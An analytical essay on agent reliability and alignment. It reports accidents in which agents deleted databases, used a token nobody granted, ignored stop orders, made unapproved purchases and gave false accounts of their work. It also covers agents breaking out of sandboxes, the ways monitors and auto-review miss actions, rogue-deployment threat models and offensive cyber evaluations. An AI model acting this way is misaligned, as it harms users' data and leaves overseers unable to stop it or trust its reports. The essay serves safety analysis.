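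*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools for investigators. Wijk and colleagues had an unusual amount of this material, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and withheld some figures as trade secrets. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Wijk's team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

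## Accident reports and safeguard tests: where the same fix serves both aims

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days working around their limits. Other agents have done harm within minutes, by deleting the wrong data or buying something nobody asked for. Rabanser and colleagues cite two such accidents, involving Replit's coding agent and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, as failures of reliability. But each agent also broke a rule, so a researcher could just as well cite them as failures of alignment.

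### Deleted data and expensive eggs

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent, which writes and runs software on request. The project was under a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it by hand. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the restore function.

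Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a better restore function and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones automatically. In a post that NDTV reproduces, Masad wrote that the separation would "prevent this categorically". Unlike the code freeze, the separation does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

Operator's accident came a few months earlier and did much less damage. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery sites that had his credit cards on file. His Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including a tip and fees, and reported the total as $19.68. Fowler had only asked it to find eggs, and OpenAI had designed Operator to ask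 for confirmation before any purchase.

Figures OpenAI published before the purchase suggested that Operator was likely to skip a confirmation sooner or later. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 harmful mistakes in 100 typical tasks when the model had no safeguards. Five of these were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person. With safeguards, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 test tasks. At that rate, the chance that Operator skips at least one confirmation in ten purchases is 57%, if the omissions are independent.

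A skipped confirmation does no harm if the purchase is right, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. But a wrong purchase and a skipped confirmation can have the same cause. If Operator interpreted "find" as "buy", it may also have treated the request as approval. Another safeguard, watch mode, did not rely on the model's judgement. It paused the agent on certain sensitive sites whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Fowler had walked away from his computer, so watch mode would probably have prevented the purchase if it had covered grocery sites.

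OpenAI told Fowler that it was making the confirmation requirements stricter. It later rebuilt Operator on its o3 model and gave the new version extra training on when to ask for confirmation. This training should serve both aims, since teaching the agent to follow its developer's rule also makes its purchases more dependable.

### A wrong guess and a lost instruction

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine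 seconds and also erased the backups. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. That instruction concerned version-control software, so the deletion violated its purpose more clearly than its exact wording.

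The agent did serious harm only because it both guessed wrong and acted without asking. PocketOS would have lost only some test data if the guess had been right, and Crane could have corrected the guess if the agent had asked first.

Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered all the data from its off-site copies. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that people who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes a change that gives programs the same 48 hours. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

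TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes. He complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab maintains that narrower tokens existed but admits that the steps for creating one did not make that option obvious.

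In the fourth accident, an agent lost an instruction. Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had used an agent called OpenClaw to sort a test inbox. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this had worked for weeks before Yue tried the agent on her real inbox. She had told it to suggest what to delete and do nothing until she agreed. In a post that Willison quotes, she explains that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room. The instruction was lost in the process.

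The agent started deleting emails. Yue told it to stop three times within about three minutes, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails.

Forgetting the instruction was a failure of reliability, but the ignored orders are harder to classify. OpenClaw's harness treated only certain exact phrases as stop commands. Within days of the accident, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and accepted exclamation marks. Yue's messages may therefore have reached the model as ordinary conversation, if they reached it in time. In the new version, the phrase must still be the whole message, so a stop button would be safer for someone in a hurry.

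Yue was not certain of the whole cause. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and wondered whether she had missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

| Agent | Apparent error | Limit it crossed | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Wrong answer about restoring the data | Code freeze | Separate development and production databases |
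| Operator | Took a request to find eggs as a request to buy them | Developer's rule to confirm purchases | Stricter confirmation and extra training |
| PocketOS's coding agent | Wrong guess about what a deletion would affect | Instruction not to take destructive steps unasked | 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| OpenClaw | Lost the user's instruction | Orders to stop | More phrases that count as a stop command |

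Each agent made an error and crossed a limit. Better memory would probably have saved Yue's emails, and better knowledge of the hosting service would have saved PocketOS's data. These cases support the claim that more reliability usually means less harm, though four accidents that became famous cannot show how often this is true.

### Tracing the cause

Aviation investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from the airline's organisation down to the last mistake in the cockpit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adapts this method and sorts the causes into three groups. System factors include the agent's training, its standing instructions and its harness. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

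This sorting helps show who could have prevented an accident. At PocketOS, the agent's wrong guess was a cognitive error. The powerful token the agent could access was a contextual factor that Crane or Railway could have removed. The harness that allowed the deletion was a system factor that only Cursor, the maker of the coding tool, could have changed.

Outsiders seldom have the records they need to apply the method. Incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out an agent's written reasoning. For these four accidents, the public has mainly screenshots, company statements and the explanations that agents gave when asked. These explanations are weak evidence, because a model writes them afterward and may have no record of what led to the action. Replit's agent, for example, wrote that it had panicked. Without better records, it is hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood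 a rule or put the task ahead of it.

### Fixes that work whatever the cause

Many fixes work even when nobody has established why the agent misbehaved. Anthropic, explaining the automatic checks in its coding tool Claude Code, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be too eager, make an honest mistake, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. It tuned the checks to eagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of those.

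Least privilege is one way to block an action. If the invoice agent can write only to open accounting periods, it cannot alter the locked books, whether it tries to by mistake, after confusing two dates, or deliberately, to finish its task. But PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it, so a company also has to look for passwords and tokens the agent could find, and replace long-lived ones with ones that expire soon.

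Keeping test and production systems separate protects real data from mistakes made in testing, but only if no credential the agent can find in one environment works in the other. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token worked outside it too.

Reversible actions limit the damage when these barriers fail. Lemkin and Crane both recovered their data because a usable copy survived. Railway aims to make destructive actions slow and recovery fast. The means of recovery must be outside the agent's control, or an agent trying to free up storage might delete the backups too. But a company can't take back a leaked file, and recovering a payment may depend on the recipient's goodwill.

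A person can confirm actions like these before the agent takes them. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Operator's confirmations were weaker because the model had to decide when to ask.

Clear stopping conditions are necessary because a harness can treat a deliberate stop as a fault. OpenAI now monitors some customers' agents and can stop a conversation if an agent seems to be misinterpreting its instructions. The customer's software then receives an error with a distinct code. OpenAI's guide *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically and to have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended task. A harness that retries after every error would undo the stop, just as an automatic restart would undo the financial controller's attempt to kill the invoice agent's process.

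Abdelwahab observes that people who notice a mistake usually stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. A harness that limits what an agent may do after an error would prevent some of this.

A review of the whole run can catch what checks on single steps miss, but it takes time. OpenAI's monitor runs while the agent keeps working, so the harm may be done before the monitor reacts, and stopping the agent does not reverse it. A nine-second deletion, for example, would probably finish before the monitor could stop it. If deletions are reversible, reviewers have 48 hours to notice a mistaken one. The monitor also does not cover every way of connecting to OpenAI's models, and for some connections it can only send an alert.

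These measures tend to work better against errors than against an agent that is trying to get past them, because a persistent search may find a gap that a random error would seldom hit. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face break-in. It now assumes that any single control may fail, calls for several independent controls for each security aim, and is developing tools that use its own models to test the controls regularly. A company worried only about honest mistakes could manage with far fewer controls and much less testing.

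### OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards

OpenAI has tested some of these measures against its own incidents. After the break-in, it built a test of how readily agents working on ExploitGym compromise infrastructure outside their task. It compared the brief, generic instructions it uses for research models with the harness and standing instructions of its coding product, Codex, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce the tendency to less than 1% of its original level.

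That is a large effect for a change that requires no new training. It suggests that much of the overstepping depended on the agents' instructions and surroundings, as resistance to shutdown depended on wording in the earlier experiments. But OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result does not show which mattered more. It would also help to know whether agents completed fewer tasks under the stricter set-up.

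Even a hundredfold reduction may leave a problem at this scale. If it applied to the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, it would leave 12, and one agent was enough to find and share the Hugging Face passwords.

OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on records of the incident. In normal use, a second model examines any action that needs special permission, and the system then blocks the action or asks the user. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. But a test on records can't show how the agent would have responded to being blocked. An early refusal might have ended the attack, or the agent might have learned from it and tried something else.

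According to OpenAI, the monitor it now uses to check agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so an alert alone would not have been enough. OpenAI therefore now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

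OpenAI separately tested new safeguards on the long-running model that had published its results on GitHub. It recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the safeguards reviewing the whole run. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity.

One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the agent had permission to end. It timed out before doing any damage, but the incident would have been more serious on a faster machine. OpenAI also cautions that the model may not have repeated its original misbehaviour in every replay, because its choices vary and the reconstructions were imperfect.

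OpenAI designed, ran and reported all these tests itself, mostly in hindsight. A safeguard built with particular incidents in mind should do well on those incidents. The same caution applies to Anthropic's argument that its products' safeguards would have added a layer of defence that was missing from cybersecurity tests in which its models misbehaved. Outside reviewers have found gaps in developers' monitoring.

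One test that did not start from past incidents gave a much worse result. Researchers gave Claude Code 128 versions of routine maintenance jobs, such as cancelling tasks or clearing out old files, varying how precise, far-reaching and risky the request was. According to a second-hand summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the automatic checks let through 115 of the 142 actions that went too far (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones.

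Anthropic had reported that the checks missed 17% of overeager actions from real use. Both figures could be right, because they come from different sets of actions. But a company that relied on the 17% could find that the checks miss far more actions than it expected if its staff wrote vaguer requests than the ones behind Anthropic's figure.

### Better tests or a better-behaved model?

Yoav Hollander, an engineer who spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars, sees the GitHub incident partly as a failure to test a known requirement. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already covers conflicts like the one between OpenAI's instructions and the contest's. Under those rules, a model should follow an explicit instruction from the person in charge over one that comes with the task, and it should ask before taking a step that could have serious or irreversible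 consequences.

Hollander then looked at the tests OpenAI has published for these rules and found 47 for the general rule about whose instructions come first, but none for the clause on when users implicitly give authority to material the agent reads, or for confirming before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it uses internal tests for agents, so its actual coverage may be better. The Mars Polar Lander had a similar gap between its written rules and its tests.

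Hollander proposes using coverage-driven verification, a method from chip design. Engineers list the ways situations can differ, such as where an instruction comes from, how it conflicts with another, whether the action is reversible and how late in the run the conflict arises. They generate random tests across the combinations and count the failures in each. Developers can then train the model on the combinations where it does poorly and test it again on scenarios it has not seen.

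Suppose there are three sources of instructions, three kinds of conflict, two levels of reversibility and three stages of a run. That gives 54 combinations, so testing each one 100 times takes 5,400 runs. This is feasible for a large developer, but a combination that never fails in its 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

The method suits several of the accidents. Before the accident, Yue's agent had run only on a small inbox, and a test that placed the conflict late in a long run might have exposed its tendency to forget. OpenAI's results give the method some support: when a model improved on tests based on real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. Hollander's tests would also cover conflicts that have not yet caused an incident.

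Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had raised a more basic objection to OpenAI's fixes before Hollander wrote about them. Mowshowitz approves of monitoring as one layer of defence. But if a model will break out of its sandbox whenever that helps it finish a task, he does not consider catching it each time a medium- or long-term solution. A capable model that gets many attempts and can see what triggers an alarm will eventually avoid the alarm. Better memory for instructions may help a little, but he doubts that forgetting was the main problem. On this view, if developers patch one incident after another, the cause will still be there in a more capable successor.

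Hollander and Mowshowitz's disagreement depends partly on what one measures. The number of harmful actions that get through is the number of attempts times the share the monitor misses. If a model makes ten attempts a day and the monitor misses 1% of them, about one gets through every ten days. If its successor makes as many attempts but the monitor misses 10%, about one gets through every day.

OpenAI's replays mostly measured how many attempts the safeguards caught, while Mowshowitz had hoped for evidence that the model now rarely tried. The hundredfold reduction OpenAI reported a month later is closer to that. But it came from the harness and instructions, so the tendency may return when someone runs the model without them.

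Mowshowitz's argument is most convincing for agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, which had days to try and shared what they learned with one another. It also fits the office experiments, in which agents had usually written down the rule before breaking it. It is less convincing for the egg purchase, because nothing suggests that Operator would have looked for another way to buy eggs if the harness had blocked the first.

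Hollander has the better case where developers can describe a conflict in advance and the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. For example, a user might ask an agent to prepare a software release without publishing it, when the project's own instructions end with publication. Hollander accepts that the method does not deal with a model that tries to defeat the tests, and expects the method to help less with containing an agent that can break out of its sandbox.

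The same tests could address both concerns, because Hollander wants an evaluator separate from the live monitor to judge what the agent did. For the invoice agent, the company would vary who had locked the books, why, and how far into the night's work the agent was when it discovered the lock. It would record how often the agent tried to write to the locked books and how often the database refused. If the database always refused but the agent still tried on most nights, the books would be safe only until an agent found another way in, such as a password in an unrelated file.

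## Threat reports and risk assessments: when an agent's errors limit the harm

Besides the safeguards companies install, an agent's own mistakes can prevent harm, as when the invoice agent loses track halfway through helping a bookkeeper commit fraud. If such mistakes have limited many harmful uses, making agents more reliable removes an unintended protection.

### An espionage campaign slowed by false results

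In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

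Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved major decisions, such as what data to take. The group's harness saved Claude's progress across sessions spanning several days, and Claude's notes let one operator hand over to another. These are ordinary reliability features, like the invoice agent's saved list of matched invoices.

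However, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic calls "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

It is hard to tell how big the obstacle was. Anthropic does not give a rate of false results, and some break-ins may have failed because the targets had good defences. The time the operators spent suggests checking was fairly quick. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes; in another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. If those minutes included all the checking, one person could have supervised roughly 20 such jobs at once.

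An agent's false results protect a target only while they take the attacker a lot of work to detect. An attacker who can pick them out can still use the true results, so even an agent that is wrong half the time can do a lot of damage.

### From three runs in ten to every run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising each step's success rate from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30%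 to 60%.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its builders did not plant a way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) gives the number of runs, the time and the cost in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

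| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

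OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Full autonomy, which Anthropic had described as out of reach a year earlier, is therefore possible under test conditions.

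Those conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.

The test also counted break-ins, not false reports, so the newer models may still be inventing results, but whatever errors they made no longer kept them from finishing. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks.

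Success rates also rose in other tests, though failures were still more common there. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. On full attack scenarios that require recovering from failures, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On attacks against real software and hardware, success on the tasks rated hard rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite".

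AISI also tracks reliability over time. It estimates the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year.

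How much protection an attacker's errors still give depends on whether anyone notices them. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s, a failed attack alerts the defenders with probability d, and the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens. The chance of getting in before raising an alarm is

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until it gets in or raises an alarm. If half of all failures raise an alarm, an attacker with a 30% success rate per attempt gets in 46% of the time, and one with a 95% success rate gets in 97% of the time. If failures never raise an alarm, both eventually get in, and the less reliable attacker just needs three or four attempts on average instead of about one. AISI notes that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. These networks therefore leave out the conditions in which an agent's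 errors would protect a company most.

### Novices who could not spot the errors

The operators of the espionage campaign knew enough to check Claude's work. People without that knowledge may get much less from the same model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

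Four people with the models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. People with the models asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. During the study, they became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

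Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. If so, a model's errors limit the harm novices can do more than the harm experts can do, and fixing them would help novices more. Novices would still need manual skill for laboratory work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but so few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also now well over a year old.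 Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Agents with nobody to correct them

Mistakes should hinder an agent more when it acts against its developer's wishes than when it works for a criminal, because it has no operator to catch them. METR, the evaluation group that catalogued agent incidents, studied the danger from such agents in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in the first half of 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The risk report's main conclusion, as given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge.

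Keeping such a deployment going is harder than starting it. According to the campaign newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found that the agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to run one that could withstand a serious investigation. METR also warned that the agents' means, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly within months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July kept going for days but left investigators plenty of evidence.

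In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

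Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. METR agrees mostly because of something like the first claim, which is the one most likely to stop being true as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly with scale. It had also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

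Unreliability is only one kind of limit on capability, and retries will not help a model that does not know how to do a task. But some of METR's judgements explicitly consider reliability. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that it was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

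Such limits are also becoming harder to establish. METR's tasks were too easy to measure the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A company that relies on its agents' errors to limit harm therefore needs to know when the agents stop making them, and its tests may not detect the change in time.

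### Would aligned agents make misuse worse?

The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that alignment might make people less safe, though one would expect it to matter more if agents' errors offer less protection. Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* sets out the argument and replies to it. Yum considers language agents, which are built around language models and may be easier to align than other systems. A system that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to control, whereas misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when translation software garbles a name. Yum concludes that progress on alignment probably does more harm than good.

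Kirk-Giannini accepts there may be a trade-off but objects to how Yum weighs it. Yum lists good outcomes of AI, such as better cancer detection, against bad ones, such as cyberattacks and surveillance. Many of these would happen whether or not anyone solved alignment, so they should not count for or against it. The right comparison is between the chances of a safe outcome with and without an alignment method. Yum's list also leaves out the disaster that alignment is meant to prevent, in which people lose control of a capable system.

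Suppose an alignment method cuts the chance of a misalignment disaster from 5% to 1% but raises the chance of a misuse disaster from 2% to 4%. If the two disasters are equally bad, the method is worth having, because the total falls from 7% to 5%. If the chance of a misuse disaster rose to 8% instead, the total would be 9% and Yum would be right. These numbers are invented, and neither philosopher offers an estimate that would settle the question.

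Kirk-Giannini's argument about harmless failures is stronger than Yum's. Garbled translations come from simple systems, while people who worry about misalignment are concerned with capable agents that competently do something nobody intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were of this kind. Yum's point is stronger for weak agents, whose failures are often harmless, but it becomes weaker as agents become more reliable.

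The dispute also depends on whose intentions an aligned agent follows. Alignment helps criminals if the agent obeys whoever is using it, but much less if it also keeps within limits set by its developers. The developers may be malicious too, however, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to accept different limits. In 2025, AISI measured open-weight models as 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It later found that the gap had narrowed, though it could not tell whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

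### Is refusal reliability or alignment?

An agent needs both alignment and reliability to refuse harmful requests dependably. Alignment concerns which requests it should refuse, because its developers set those limits. Reliability concerns whether it refuses them every time, regardless of their wording or the length of the conversation. For example, an agent that refuses to carry out a fraud on Monday but does so on Tuesday has the right limit but applies it unreliably, while an agent that consistently refuses to pay any new supplier is reliably applying the wrong limit.

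When an agent becomes more reliable at completing tasks, it also has to refuse more harmful requests to keep harm from rising. Suppose an agent accepts 18% of harmful requests but makes so many errors that it completes only 5% of those. It then does harm on 0.9% of harmful requests. If an upgrade lets it complete 90% of the harmful requests it accepts, it can accept no more than 1% of harmful requests to keep harm at the same level, so its refusal rate must rise from 82% to 99%.

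Even a perfectly consistent agent can refuse only what it can recognise as harmful. In the espionage campaign, each of Claude's tasks looked legitimate on its own, and Claude lacked the wider context. Only the campaign's sustained activity eventually revealed it. Likewise, the invoice agent has no reason to refuse a bill from a fake company if the paperwork is in order.

The filters developers use outside the model to block harmful requests also need to be reliable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filtering. After discovering it, the company raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A dependable agent could do far more harm during such a gap than one that makes many errors.

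### What defenders gain

The same improvements help people who protect computer systems. Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to release capable models, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the espionage campaign. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that using AI for defence can do much to manage the risks.

Defenders may need reliability more than attackers do. If an agent reports 100 weaknesses and only 20 are real, an attacker can stop at the first one that works, but a defender has to investigate all 100. The defender also has to repair the real ones without breaking systems that people are using.

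A company could use an agent to attack a copy of its own network and then fix whatever it finds. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 runs against a network like Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 in model usage. But repairing a weakness often takes longer than finding it. An attacker can use the weakness the same day, while a company may need weeks to test a fix and install it everywhere. Better agents are therefore likely to benefit mostly organisations with enough security staff to act on the results, and to benefit small firms with none less. After AISI published its findings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

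None of this evidence shows whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. It does count against deliberately leaving agents unreliable, since that would also deprive defenders of dependable tools and cause more accidents for ordinary users. A developer can instead give vetted security teams wider access than the public gets, though the espionage campaign shows that this approach depends heavily on verifying who they are.

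### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so its view that the campaign probably reflects how attackers use other leading models is an inference from one company's records. Its report also doesn't compare the campaign with what the same group could have done without AI. A state-sponsored team might have broken into some of the same organisations anyway, but more slowly and with more staff.

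Developers also decide what outsiders may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep it from rival developers. METR could still state its conclusions about risk, but readers cannot fully check how it reached them.

Threat reports probably also make malicious agents look more error-prone than they are. A company can report only the campaigns it detects, and an agent that often fails has to make more attempts, so it leaves more traces than one that succeeds the first time. If attackers' agents become more reliable, some of the most successful campaigns may never appear in a report, and the published cases could continue to show agents making mistakes long after the best agents had largely stopped making them.

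## Studies of use: how supervision changes as agents become more dependable

An agent's mistakes also keep its supervisors alert. If a finance manager finds a wrong match in the invoice agent's nightly email every week, the manager has good reason to read it closely. After six months without an error, the manager may skim the email and let the agent send payments too. Better reliability can therefore indirectly cause harm, because people check a dependable agent less and give it more to do.

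### What people did with earlier automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer handled routine control and a person watched for trouble. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults without automatic alarms, and that they will not watch a system closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

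Operators of an automated plant also lose the skill to run it themselves because they no longer practice, and they usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. A control system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it. Retries in the invoice agent's harness could also hide a fault if the manager sees a finished reconciliation but not the hundreds of failed database calls behind it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and thought the most successful ones might need the most operator training.

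Training may preserve skills, but it does less to keep people attentive. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, and of automation bias, in which they follow its wrong advice or miss what it fails to point out. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do when the finance manager reads the nightly email between other jobs. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. It also affects teams, so adding a second reviewer may help less than a company expects.

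### How a better agent can let more errors through

The number of uncaught errors is the number of tasks, times the agent's error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the invoice agent's error rate falls to a fifth of its earlier level. The company then relaxes its checks and gives the agent ten times as much work.

| Situation | Tasks | Error rate | Errors | Share missed | Errors that get through |
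|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Better agent | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Better agent, weaker review | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Better agent, weaker review, more tasks | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 60% | 12 |

Weaker review alone does not cancel the improvement here, since it lets 1.2 errors through, still fewer than the original 2. More tasks with the original quality of review would let 4 through. Both changes together let 12 through, six times the original number.

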